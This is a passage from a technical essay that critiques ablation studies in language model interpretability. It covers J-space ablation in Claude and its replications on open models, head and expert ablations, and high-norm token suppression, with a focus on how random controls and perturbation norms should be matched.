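J-lens vectors can overlap, as those for "spider" and "spiders" presumably do, so their projections have to be removed together. If V holds the ten vectors as columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse,

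$$h' = h - V V^{+} h$$

leaves h with no component along any of them. Subtracting ten separate projections would remove the shared part several times. For example, if two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.8 and h extends 9 units along each, the part of h in their plane is 9.5 units long. Subtracting the two projections separately would change h by 17.1 units.

Step 1 is meant to ensure that the ablation doesn't just stop Claude from saying its answer. It also affects the two kinds of question differently. At the end of both spider questions, the rule protects "8" if the intact model ranks it among the ten most likely tokens. It doesn't protect "spider", the intermediate that only the web-spinning question leaves unstated. The ablation is therefore aimed at the extra step in two-hop questions, which suits the study's purpose. But a control without a similar rule would differ from the target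 in more than its directions.

### What Claude lost and kept

The researchers ablated the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at three strengths (light, medium and heavy), which differ in the range of layers ablated. The intact model answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly. Heavy ablation lowered its accuracy to near zero.

They also compared the intact and ablated models' most likely next tokens on ordinary text. At most positions, the ablation disturbed the prediction much less than it did on two-hop questions. The disrupted predictions given as examples depended on unstated context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In these cases, the ablated model's continuation was still fluent but more generic.

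The researchers then tested fourteen tasks, using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, without ablation, as a reference.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At or near the intact score, even under heavy ablation | MMLU, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) |
| Well below intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, TriviaQA, two-hop questions, translating, writing sonnets |
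| More robust with written steps than without | GSM8K word problems |

The tasks in this experiment do not divide neatly into reasoning and recall, although Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe flexible reasoning as "selectively impaired" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of invited responses. MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, but performance fell only on TriviaQA. Performance also held on the odd-one-out task, which requires some comparison.

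Format may explain part of the difference, since MMLU supplies the possible answers and TriviaQA doesn't. In all five spared tasks, the model can pick an option, make a judgement or copy words from the prompt, whereas the seven impaired tasks require it to produce its own answer. J-lens vectors represent words the model may say later, but step 1 protects only likely next tokens. The ablation could therefore remove a rhyme Claude has planned for the end of a line, or a name it will need later in a summary. This would harm writing even if no reasoning were involved.

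The GSM8K results count against this explanation. Removing the J-space hurt written solutions much less than direct answers to the same problems, even though the solutions are long. The researchers suggest that Claude depends less on the J-space when it can write down its intermediate results. Generic damage would not obviously produce this pattern, because a long solution has more places for an error. However, Claude is probably less certain of direct answers to word problems even before the ablation. The scores are also relative to the intact model, which can exaggerate the loss on a harder task. For example, a 10-point drop is a relative loss of 10.5% from a score of 95%, but 20% from a score of 50%.

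The researchers call the spared tasks "automatic" and suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as an operational definition of automaticity. Under that definition, the claim that ablation spares automatic tasks would be true whatever the results were, so to test it they would need to classify the tasks before ablating anything. They do give one-step factual recall as an example of automatic processing, and TriviaQA looks like a counterexample. But trivia questions often describe their subject indirectly, so some of them may be two-hop questions. Matched pairs such as the two spider questions would be more informative than comparing whole benchmarks.

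### Which of the Claude results have a control

Generic damage to a model would probably reduce its accuracy less on ordinary text than on two-hop questions, because many next tokens in ordinary text are almost certain. For example, a model could lose a lot of information and still predict "America" after "the United States of". The gap between text and two-hop accuracy therefore needs to be compared with the gap under a random control.

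| Result on Claude | Comparison | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop accuracy and text prediction, medium ablation | Random directions | Figure caption doesn't mention matching |
| Two-hop accuracy and text prediction, light and heavy ablation | No random control in the figure | Not applicable |
| The fourteen tasks | Intact Haiku 4.5 | Not applicable |
| Descriptions of experience | Directions from other sources | Matched at each layer and position |
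| Naming an item after a swap | The rest of the same concept's vector | Matched |

The study infers a targeted effect on two-hop questions from the gap between those questions and ordinary text. The random-direction control is relevant to that inference only at medium strength. For the fourteen tasks, the comparison with Haiku gives a sense of how large the losses are, but it can't show whether a random change of the same size would have caused them.

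Matching only the number of directions would be especially misleading here, because the ablation picks the most active vectors from a whole vocabulary. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, ten random directions held about 0.24% of the squared length of h. If a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens had J-lens vectors pointing in random directions, the ten most active would together hold nearly 4%, simply because they were selected from so many. If h had length 100, removing them would change it by about 19 units, compared with 4.9 for ten random directions chosen in advance.

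A better control would include the selection step. The researcher could apply one random rotation to all the J-lens vectors, which preserves the angles between them, and then find the ten most active rotated vectors at each position. The researcher would still need to scale the change along these vectors to the norm of the target's change, since h probably has a larger component along the real J-lens vectors than along the rotated ones.

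The study's controls for descriptions of experience come closer to this design. The researchers asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness and had another model judge whether the responses used experiential language. Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors in layers 38 to 54, the first third of the workspace, made the responses much more mechanical in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Control perturbations of the same norm left the judge's score near its starting level.

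An extended set of controls on Sonnet 4.5 removed realistic content, using directions from two kinds of dictionary. One held Claude's own activations on unrelated text, in some cases with their main J-lens components removed. The other held sparse autoencoder features, in some cases only those least aligned with the J-space. At each position, the researchers weakened the activation along the one or ten dictionary directions most aligned with it, and scaled the change to the norm that a J-space ablation would have had at the same layer and position.

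The controls make it unlikely that general disturbance caused the change in Claude's style. The ablation also had more effect than the controls on direct questions about Claude's experience, though less than it had on the open-ended prompts. It also reduced experiential language in descriptions of other people and in stories, while lowering the graded quality of the stories only modestly. These results don't show how a matched control would affect performance on TriviaQA or on two-hop questions under heavy ablation, but the same method could test both.

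The researchers also matched norms in a swap experiment, in which Claude thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. They split each concept's average activation into its J-space component, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then swapped one item for another using each part separately, scaling all the changes to the same magnitude. Swapping the J-space component brought the new item into Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

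On 90 two-hop prompts, a similar swap of the unstated intermediate changed the top answer to the matching one in 61% of trials when it used the J-space component and 28% when it used the remainder. When the researchers held the intermediate's J-space coordinates at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. They don't report matching the magnitudes of the two swaps in this experiment, but the remainder held 85% to 90% of the variance in these vectors, so it seems unlikely that the J-space component succeeded because it made a larger change.

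These swaps are stronger evidence about reasoning than the drop in accuracy under ablation, because a generic disturbance would rarely produce the specific answer that follows from a new intermediate.

### Two readings of the Gemma result

*JLence* is one person's unreviewed code on GitHub, which reimplements the J-lens from a description in a post and tests it on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its author reports reproducing five of six main findings, but not the selective damage to reasoning. In one of the reproduced results, the J-lens found "Paris" in the middle layers when a prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is.

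On the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models, the author removed the most active J-lens vectors at each position while the model generated its answer, varying the number of vectors and the layers. The models could still reason, and their scores sometimes improved. The author attributes the improvement to format, because the ablation stopped the models from filling their answers with blanks, as in a school exam. The scores without ablation may therefore have partly measured formatting. A random control of "equal size" did at least as much damage as the J-space ablation.

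For the instruction-tuned 9B Gemma model, the author used a different ablation. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, supplied 40 fixed directions to represent the J-space. The code projected these out of layers 15 to 32 and compared the damage with that from a "matched" random subspace:

| | Drop in reasoning | Drop in automatic abilities |
|---|---|---|
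| J-space subspace | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| Random subspace | 31.8% | 42.9% |

The author concludes that the damage wasn't selective, based on the first column, where ablating the J-space did only 3.8 more damage than the control. If removing random directions harms reasoning almost as much as removing J-space directions, there is little reason to think reasoning depends especially on the J-space. The author describes the J-space ablation as gentler on the automatic tasks, not more targeted.

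The selective effect, as the previous section defined it, leads to a different reading:

$$S = (35.6 - 31.8) - (17.4 - 42.9) = 29.3$$

Random damage harmed the automatic tasks more than reasoning. The J-space ablation harmed reasoning more, a strong shift from the random result. "Gentler" is a poor description of the J-space ablation, because a generally gentler ablation should have spared reasoning too.

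The value of S suggests that the 40 directions contain relatively little of what the automatic tasks need. It doesn't show that they contain more of what reasoning needs than random directions do, because 25.5 of the 29.3 comes from the automatic tasks. The Claude study's claim includes both points, so the Gemma result supports at most half of it.

How much this result shows depends on the tasks and the number of questions, which the project's README (its summary page) doesn't list. With 50 questions of each kind, S could have a standard error of about 14 points if the researcher treated the runs as independent, so 29.3 would be only about two standard errors above zero.

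The README also doesn't specify whether the percentages are percentage points or shares of the intact score. If they are shares and the intact model scored 60% on reasoning and 90% on automatic tasks, S would be about 25 points, so its sign would stay the same. If they are points, both ablations may have pushed reasoning close to zero. An intact reasoning score of 36%, for example, would leave almost no room for further loss. The random ablation could then have been a much larger disturbance overall, but the extra damage would show only on the automatic tasks.

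The control is described as "matched", but the README gives no norms, so we can't tell whether the perturbation norms were equal. This Gemma model has 3,584 dimensions, so ordinarily projecting out 40 random directions would remove about 1.1% of the squared length of h at each layer. It seems surprising that the model would lose 42.9% of its automatic abilities as a result, even over 18 layers. The author may have scaled up the control, or the one random subspace in the comparison may have been unusually harmful. Testing several random subspaces and recording the norms would distinguish these possibilities.

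The author also tried to reproduce an experiment in which the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's J-space after it had read a Spanish passage. Across eight passages, Claude then named French as the language and gave French answers to related questions, such as naming a French author, but continued the passage in Spanish. In the 9B Gemma model, the swap also turned the continuation into French. The author therefore concludes that J-space directions in these smaller models affect everything the model does. But in Claude, the researchers applied the swap only to the question's tokens, and the README doesn't specify which tokens the swap covered in Gemma. A swap that also covered the continuation would be more likely to change its language.

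### Ten directions in looped and ordinary transformers

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* compares an ordinary 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B, with the looped models Ouro and Huginn. Deleting the answer word's direction caused many errors, while deleting an unrelated word's direction caused none. Deleting the direction of the concept the question was about left Qwen with 72% of its correct answers, Ouro with 71% and Huginn with 61%.

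A wider ablation in the same paper resembles the one on Claude. At each layer and position, it removed the span of the ten J-lens vectors that best reconstructed the activation. The control removed the span of ten J-lens vectors for fixed, randomly chosen tokens, and left 87% to 97% of answers correct in every model.

| Model | Where the ten directions were removed | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
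| Qwen3.6-27B | Middle layers, 24 to 48 of 64 | 64% |
| Ouro | Second of four loops | 6 of 42 |
| Huginn | Last stretch of repetitions | 0 of 28 |
| Huginn | Second-to-last stretch | 27 of 28 |

In Qwen, the control left 97% of answers correct. The paper correctly concludes that the damage came from the particular directions, because removing just any ten dimensions would not have caused it. However, the target ablation removed the ten vectors that best fitted each activation, while the control removed the vectors for the same ten tokens everywhere. The target ablation must therefore have generally removed more of h, so the comparison doesn't show what a random change of equal norm would have done.

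Huginn's second-to-last stretch is a more informative comparison in one respect, because the directions removed there also fitted the activations. All but one of the answers survived, so removing well-fitting directions is not always harmful. But Huginn feeds its encoding of the prompt back in at each repetition, so it could recompute what the earlier ablation had removed. Ablating the last stretch may have been damaging partly because it left too little time for this.

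The experiment measures whether models keep their correct answers after the ablation. It doesn't compare losses on two-hop questions with losses on matched single-fact questions, so it can't show that the ablation selectively impairs reasoning. It does show that removing active J-lens directions can do considerable damage in open models, including Ouro, which has only 2.6 billion parameters.

### Nanda's review and replication

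The Claude study's researchers also invited a review from Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. It appears in the same collection as the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues. Nanda considers the study strong evidence that language models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. He thinks the J-lens usefully approximates that memory, and he finds the swaps of unstated intermediate results particularly convincing.

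Nanda also explains why ablating J-lens vectors may give misleading results. A J-lens vector for a concept only approximates the direction that the model uses, so removing it may delete only part of the concept and could fail to reveal that the model depends on it. A researcher can compensate by subtracting more than the activation contains, but this also shifts the activation further along the part of the vector that is wrong, which could itself damage the model.

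Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tested the J-lens on Qwen3.6-27B, averaging the Jacobian over 25 prompts instead of 1,000. Some findings carried over, including those about concepts shared between languages. Instructions to think about something moderately affected the J-lens readings. Experiments on planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to experimental errors or a weaker model.

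Two-hop questions gave an ambiguous result. Swapping the intermediate changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" may share a general component for things that are French, so swapping "France" for "China" could change "Paris" to "Beijing" without a second lookup. In Claude, the intermediate swap took effect earlier in the network than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which a shared component does not easily explain. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to separate the two explanations.

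The replication did not include the broad J-space ablation, so it did not test the results on two-hop accuracy or the fourteen tasks. The one ablation Nanda describes targeted J-lens vectors that were active when Qwen read ambiguous sentences. These vectors belonged to a few Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does it mean". Removing them had little effect, but subtracting larger amounts made Qwen less likely to recognise puns or continue rhymes. This fits Nanda's warning that an ablation may remove only part of a concept, though he also notes that strong steering may simply break the model.

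### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Directions removed | Random control | Reasoning compared with other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ten, chosen at each token | Random directions, medium strength | Yes, large difference |
| *JLence*, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B | Most active, chosen at each token | Same number or size | Yes, reasoning survived |
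| *JLence*, Gemma-2 9B | 40, fixed | Random subspace | Yes, two readings |
| *Looped Transformers*, three open models | Ten, chosen at each token | Ten fixed random tokens | No |

*JLence* favours model size as the explanation and suggests that the selective effect appears only in much larger models. Swaps of the intermediate also succeeded less often on Haiku 4.5 (54%) than on Sonnet 4.5 (70%). Small models are often poor at two-hop questions, and a model that rarely combines two facts internally has little of that ability for an ablation to remove.

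But the open-model results don't improve steadily with size. In one check, the author swapped "France" for "China" and tested whether this also affected questions about Germany. In the 7B Qwen model, the swap didn't affect the answers about Germany. In the 9B Gemma model, it raised the probability of "Beijing" as the capital of Germany to 0.72. The models come from different families, so size may still have an effect, but size alone doesn't determine how specific the directions are.

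The choice between fixed and changing directions probably matters more for the Gemma result. The J-space is a union of many small cones, and 40 fixed directions can capture only what many J-lens vectors have in common. These directions might represent broad properties, such as whether a word is a noun or which language it belongs to, and removing them could leave much of the difference between "spider" and "ant" intact. But the two Qwen models could still reason even when the author chose the directions separately at each token, so fixed directions can't explain all the negative results.

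The author also suggests that the study of Claude used a learned dictionary and a more elaborate method of reconstructing the J-space. This seems to overstate the difference, because J-lens vectors come directly from the averaged Jacobian, without dictionary training, and the Claude ablation selected the ten most active ones.

The quality of the vectors could matter too. For the 9B model, the README recommends averaging over about 128 tokens, in eight fragments of 16, to save memory. Fragments this short cannot capture effects on words more than 15 tokens away. Nanda reports that in the original study's tests, ten prompts worked almost as well as 1,000, and even one gave respectable results. A small sample may therefore be enough for reading concepts, but removing them depends more on having accurate directions.

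The controls are the largest source of uncertainty because they could explain differences in either direction. The control in the looped-transformer study was probably much smaller than its target, which would make the J-space look more important. The Gemma control did surprising damage, which would make the J-space look less important to reasoning. The fourteen tasks on Claude have no random-ablation control, so Claude's losses on them can't be compared with the losses from either open-model control.

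Qwen3.6-27B would be a good model for testing these explanations separately, since two groups have already computed J-lens vectors for it. A researcher could remove ten directions chosen at each token in one run and a fixed subspace in another, using the same layers and the same matched pairs of two-hop and single-fact questions. Each ablation would need its own controls, matched to its norm at every layer and position, and the controls for the per-token ablation would also need directions chosen at each token. If only the per-token ablation had a selective effect, the use of a fixed subspace would be a likely reason for the Gemma result. If neither ablation did, repeating the experiment on smaller and larger models from the same family would test whether size explains the difference from Claude.

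## Checking published claims about heads, experts and high-norm tokens

Most published ablations remove attention heads, experts or the whole vector at a token, not J-lens directions, and few report how far this moved the residual stream. A reader can still judge such a claim by asking five questions:

1. What did the researchers remove, at which layers and positions, and what did they put in its place?
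2. How large was the change? If nobody measured it, is there a reason to expect the target's change to be larger than the control's?
3. What did the control remove, and how did the researchers choose it?
4. Which tasks did they test, and would one of them fail more easily than the other under any damage?
5. Which difference supports the conclusion?

A claim that a component serves reasoning rather than recall needs a selective effect, so the study has to include a recall task.

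### Heads for propositional logic

Qwen3 and Mistral responded very differently to random ablation in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which used prompts like "A is True, B is False, (A and B) is". The model had to answer "True" or "False" immediately. The researchers searched for heads whose removal reduced support for the right answer, measured as its probability minus that of the wrong answer. They sorted these heads by attention pattern. Splitting heads attend to the commas between clauses, transmission heads gather information within a clause, and fact-retrieval heads attend to the truth values stated earlier.

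They mean-ablated either the top heads in each role or random heads with no role, at every position and on new prompts. The table shows the change in support for Qwen3-14B when the prompt listed the facts first.

| Heads removed | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
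| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | +0.04 |

Removing the heads with roles has a much larger effect than removing the random control heads, but every head with a role had already done well in a search for heads that matter. In Qwen3-8B, 370 of the 1,152 heads have a role. The random heads come from the rest, which the search had not selected, so we would expect removing them to have little effect. The experiment confirms on new prompts that the search worked, but it doesn't test whether the roles mean anything. A better control for that would draw random heads from all those that passed the search, ignoring their roles.

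The study matched the number of target and control heads but didn't report the perturbation norms. Heads that strongly affect the answer probably write longer vectors than other heads, so ablating the target heads probably produced a larger perturbation than ablating the controls.

Mistral behaved differently because its answers were much easier to overturn:

| | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
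| Intact accuracy | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy without 8 transmission heads | 80.4% | 45.2% |
| Change in support | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Accuracy without 64 transmission heads | 62.6% | 41.2% |
| Change in support | −0.65 | −0.28 |

Mistral's accuracy fell by 54 points when its average support fell by 0.14, while Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by only 34 points when its support fell by 0.65. Most of Mistral's right answers must have had only a narrow margin, so removing several heads together could overturn them, even if each head had seemed unimportant on its own.

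The choice of prompts probably contributed. The researchers kept prompts that a model answered correctly in both the original version and an altered version with the opposite answer. Qwen3-8B passed this filter on 75.4% of prompts and Mistral on 35.1%. A model that picked each answer independently at random would pass on 25%. If each model either solved a prompt reliably or answered at random, about 62% of Mistral's retained prompts would have passed by chance, compared with 11% for Qwen3-8B. The figure for Mistral is probably too high, because a model that tends to repeat one answer passes by chance less often. But an ablation could not damage logical reasoning on any prompt that Mistral answered at random.

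Removing 64 transmission heads, 64 splitting heads or a mixture of roles also left Mistral's accuracy at exactly 41.2%. This is below chance, so the damaged model was probably giving the same answer to every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 55.2% with eight heads removed and stayed there, probably for the same reason. Its intact accuracy was only 60.2%, which left almost no room to compare the roles.

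The paper's explanation is that models with spare capacity implement the mechanism more cleanly. This may be true, but narrow margins would produce the same result even if Mistral's heads were equally specialised. Comparing the models on prompts with similar support, and removing one to four heads instead of eight, would help distinguish these explanations.

All the prompts test logic, so the study can't show that any head serves reasoning more than recall. Fact-retrieval heads look up values stated in the prompt, which a model may also need to do when answering a simple question about a passage.

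### Heads for everyday reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked whether language models reason about everyday situations abstractly or by matching familiar content. In one problem, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the model must choose where the painting is now. Turning around doesn't move the painting, but both people and models did better when the object was a distant city.

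They classified heads by replacing one head's output with its output on an altered prompt. A head counted as content-sensitive if the answer changed when the altered prompt had "mountain" instead of "painting", and as abstraction-sensitive if the answer changed when it had "South" instead of "North". They then set the outputs of the top k heads of each kind to zero and measured how well the model's answers still tracked human accuracy. As a control, they zeroed k heads drawn from all the others and averaged the results of five draws for each k.

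Removing a few content-sensitive heads from Gemma-4-12b quickly reduced its agreement with people. In the paper's regression, content-sensitive heads had a coefficient of −0.21 relative to random heads, with a standard error of 0.015. Across 15 models, the coefficient was −0.124. The paper also reports that removing abstraction-sensitive heads did less harm than removing random ones. In Gemma, however, removing random heads did slightly less harm, with a difference of only 0.01 between the coefficients.

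Ablating equal numbers of heads doesn't produce equal perturbations here, because heads write vectors of different lengths, and these vectors can reinforce or cancel one another, as with sets of features.

The content-sensitive heads also tend to lie in earlier layers than the abstraction-sensitive ones, while random heads come from every depth. A change of a given length is often a larger share of h in early layers, and more layers then process the damaged vector. A fairer control would draw random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the target set, record the length of the change at every position, and keep only the sets whose changes are close in length to the target's.

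The abstraction-sensitive heads are in one respect a better control than the random heads. Studdiford and Lupyan chose them, like the heads being tested, for their effect on the answer, so selecting influential heads can't explain why ablating only one of the two kinds reduced agreement. The difference could still be due to the heads' depth in the model.

Five draws are also too few for the ranking test described earlier, so the similar results in 15 models are better evidence than the small standard error in one model.

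The conclusion is further limited because it rests on agreement with people, who answered only 71% of these problems correctly. A model that reasons better can therefore agree with them less. Studdiford and Lupyan found that removing content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy, but the evidence was weaker, with a t-value against random heads of −2.54 for accuracy and −14.69 for agreement.

In a second experiment, the scenarios differed only in an irrelevant object. For example, 79% of people recognised that coffee on a table would get colder after somebody turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% did when the scenario used stew instead of coffee. Removing content-sensitive heads again reduced agreement much more than removing random heads. The selection procedure almost guarantees part of this result, because when prompts differ only in the object, heads chosen for transmitting the object's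 influence must produce much of the variation in the model's answers. The similarity between the model's variation and people's before any heads were removed is more informative.

### High-norm tokens

In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose that the length of h shows how intensively a model is reasoning. In the last quarter of the layers, they multiplied h by 0.1 at tokens where it was unusually long. As a control, they did the same at an equal share of tokens chosen at random.

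On a word problem about three friends sharing money, Qwen reached the right total when 271 of 2,048 tokens were suppressed at random, but its text was full of stray words. When 91 high-norm tokens were suppressed instead, it stopped partway through. The table shows accuracy on whole benchmarks for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, with 1% of tokens suppressed in each layer.

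| Benchmark | Intact | Random tokens | High-norm tokens | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60.8% | 55.0% | 26.7% | 28.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 84.8% | 76.4% | 58.6% | 17.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.6% | 68.4% | 60.4% | 8.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.3% | 92.3% | 86.3% | 6.0 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 66.9% | 62.5% | 56.9% | 5.5 |

High-norm tokens clearly matter more in these models than random ones, but the study selected its targets by norm, which a norm-matched control has to equalise. Multiplying a token's vector h by 0.1 changes it by 90% of its norm, so a token with norm 400 moves by 360, while an ordinary token with norm 200 moves by only 180.

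It is less obvious that this difference causes the extra damage. The normalisation step described earlier divides h by its length, so the next layer receives the same input whether or not the researcher has shrunk h. Shrinking has its effect when the layer adds its output to the shortened h. If h had length 400 and the layer adds a vector of length 40, the addition is normally 10% as long as h. After suppression to one tenth, the two are equally long. Later layers' contributions therefore become ten times as large relative to everything earlier layers added. Shrinking h just before the final normalisation would change nothing.

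By this relative measure, the control does match the target, since both kinds of token lose 90% of their length. An experiment should therefore match the absolute change as well and see whether the result holds. Three controls would separate the main explanations:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shrink the high-norm tokens less, so that they lose the same length as the random ones | The target's change was larger |
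| Shrink other occurrences of the same words where h has an ordinary length | These words matter whatever their norm |
| Change h at the high-norm tokens by the same length in a random direction | Any disturbance at these tokens would do as much harm |

In the example, the first control would multiply the high-norm vector by 0.55, which removes 180 units. The second control matters because the high-norm tokens in late layers are often words such as "if", "but" and "so", which link the steps of an argument, while random tokens include many words that a model could follow the argument without. The layers should match too, since shrinking h early in the band leaves more layers to write over it.

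Shrinking h also weakens everything it represents, not only reasoning. Zhang and colleagues split the average activation during written reasoning into a base component of length 186.1 and a reasoning component of length 116.9. Multiplying the sum by 0.1 would remove about 167 units from the base component and 105 from the reasoning component. So by their own decomposition, most of what the suppression removes isn't specific to reasoning.

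The benchmarks don't include a simple recall task. Zhang and colleagues list MMLU-Pro under knowledge, but its questions also require reasoning, and the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. If we use it as the recall task anyway, the sign of the selective effect depends on which benchmark we use for reasoning. The effect is 20.3 points for AIME and 9.7 for BBH, but −2.0 for GSM8K and −2.5 for GPQA.

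Suppression also does more damage to longer answers. The last quarter of Qwen3-14B has ten layers, so suppressing 1% of tokens in each layer changes about 500 vectors during a 5,000-token answer and about five during a 50-token answer. This could explain part of the large effect on AIME, where solutions tend to be long.

The results probably also contain a copying error. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B have exactly the same MMLU-Pro scores with high-norm tokens suppressed at 1%, 5% and 10%: 50.87%, 24.76% and 9.22%. A comparison with knowledge should not rely on these two models until someone checks the figures.

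### Experts that help to recall a fact

Some models replace each MLP layer with many smaller ones called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and the layer sums their weighted outputs. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) asked whether one expert can account for the recall of a fact. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which uses 8 of 128 experts at a time, and Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8.

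They used a form of causal tracing, which restores a contribution instead of removing one. A prompt such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" should make the model prefer "Virginia" to a false answer, "Milan". They added noise to the words naming the road, which weakened the preference. Then, at the last position, they added the difference between one expert's output in the clean run and its output in the noisy run:

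$$\delta_e = c_e(x_{\text{clean}}) - c_e(x_{\text{noisy}})$$

The rescue is the resulting rise in the logit difference between the two answers. A layer and an expert were chosen on 128 facts and tested on 128 others. The expert also had to be active for at least half of the first 128 facts.

In Qwen3, restoring the whole expert layer at layer 44 gave an average rescue of 0.901. Restoring expert 69 alone gave 0.463, or 51.4% of that. Several controls tested whether this expert was special:

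| Control in Qwen3 | Result |
|---|---|
| Other active experts, same layer and prompt | Expert 69 rescued 0.400 more |
| An active expert with a similar router weight | Expert 69 rescued 0.459 more |
| The same comparison after scaling to equal norm | Expert 69 rescued 0.188 more |
| Expert 69's change taken from a different fact | Rescue of −0.032 instead of 0.463 |

The shuffled-fact control in the last row uses the same expert at the same position but takes the change from another fact. If adding any output of expert 69 made the model favour correct answers, this control would have worked too. It failed, which shows that the rescue depends on information about the particular fact.

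The equal-norm comparison also supports a specific effect, but the advantage shrank by 59%. Lu and colleagues write that router weight and the size of the change do not explain the advantage, but it would be more accurate to say that they don't explain all of it. Some shrinkage would be inevitable if the scaling reduced expert 69's change, but less certain if it enlarged the control's. Without matching norms, a study could have reported an advantage more than twice as large.

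In Mixtral, however, the chosen expert (number 6 in layer 19) rescued 0.175 less than the other active experts did. Mixtral activates only two experts per token, so whenever the chosen expert is active, it is compared with at most one other. But when Lu and colleagues restored both experts that the router had selected in the clean run, the pair rescued 0.303 more than randomly chosen pairs did.

A random pair has as many experts as the router's pair, but restoring it may change the model much less. The study defines the contribution of an unselected expert as zero. In 58 of the 128 cases, the router seems to have chosen the same two experts with and without noise, so restoring any of the other six would have changed nothing. Of the 28 possible pairs of the eight experts, 15 contain neither active expert, so more than half of the random controls would have left the model unchanged in those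 cases.

The other 70 cases allow a better test, because the router chose at least one different expert after the noise. The researchers could therefore form alternative pairs from experts that were active in either run. The clean pair still rescued 0.176 more than these alternatives (p = 0.0048). This effect is smaller but more convincing, because every control contained experts with something to restore.

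These controls could improve studies of reasoning, but the experiment covers only recall. Expert 69 might help with any question that needs a name at the end. Restoring its output in two-hop questions and in their matching single-fact questions would test this. The rescue was also partial, since in Qwen3 the correct word never became the most likely next token.

### Claims about both abilities

Fartale and colleagues tested both recall and reasoning. If we treat their percentages as points, the selective effect is (14 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 11 for the reasoning circuit and (2 − 2) − (15 − 2) = −13 for the recall circuit. The opposite signs are the double dissociation described earlier. The control's drop of 2% is less than one question out of 30, so a single run with one answer per question could not produce it. They must have averaged several runs or used a different score.

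The size of the ablation is harder to establish because the paper doesn't list which components the researchers removed or how many. The study classifies 239 of the model's 784 attention heads as specialised for recall, 219 for reasoning and 125 as mixed, which leaves 201 others. If the reasoning circuit included all 219 reasoning heads, any random set of equal size would include some specialised heads. A set drawn from all 784 would contain about 67 recall heads and 61 reasoning heads on average. Removing that many should noticeably damage both abilities, yet the control had almost no effect, so the researchers probably removed far fewer components.

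Its account of the layers is also inconsistent. The text places recall in early layers and reasoning mainly in layers 17 to 27. But in repeated tests, only layers 1, 2 and 18 remained classified as reasoning layers, and 15 others, including 17, 19 and 25, remained classified as recall layers. The abstract also refers to three model families, but the methods describe only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The recall and reasoning questions differ in more than reasoning. One recall question asks for the capital of France, which the model must recall from memory. Its reasoning counterpart states in the prompt that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A component that helps the model read its prompt could therefore look like a reasoning component. Matched pairs in which neither question supplies the facts would avoid this.

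Some studies report only damage to reasoning, and an intervention that damages recall more than reasoning could supply the other half of a double dissociation. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) looks like a candidate, because it edits a model's weights and this harms memorised recall more than some kinds of reasoning. Loss curvature describes how sharply a model's error rises as its weights move in a given direction.

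The study compares the original model with three edited versions, labelled K-FAC, SVD and BSN. K-FAC approximates curvature, while SVD (singular value decomposition) splits a weight matrix into parts without using curvature. These comparisons test editing methods against each other, so they don't serve the same purpose as a random edit of equal size.

Given a list of numbers rising in tens, the original model continued with 008, 018 and 028. The version edited with K-FAC wrote 008, 019 and 029, and the version edited with SVD wrote 009, 019 and 029. The version edited with BSN continued the list correctly but responded to some passages of web text by repeating the word "measure". On those passages, the K-FAC version still wrote mostly recognisable phrases, though they departed from the original. Repeating one word is a sign of general damage, so a loss of memorised text means little unless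 the model can still write normally.

The choice of tasks also matters, because a model could continue the number list by reciting a memorised page or by adding ten each time, and it's impossible to tell from the error which ability failed. Reciting a page also differs from recalling a fact, such as how many legs a spider has. The edit would therefore complete a double dissociation only in a study that tested the same model on the same tasks and found another intervention that harmed reasoning more. Combining it with the logic heads in Qwen3 or the circuits in Qwen2.5 would compare different models, tasks and kinds of damage.

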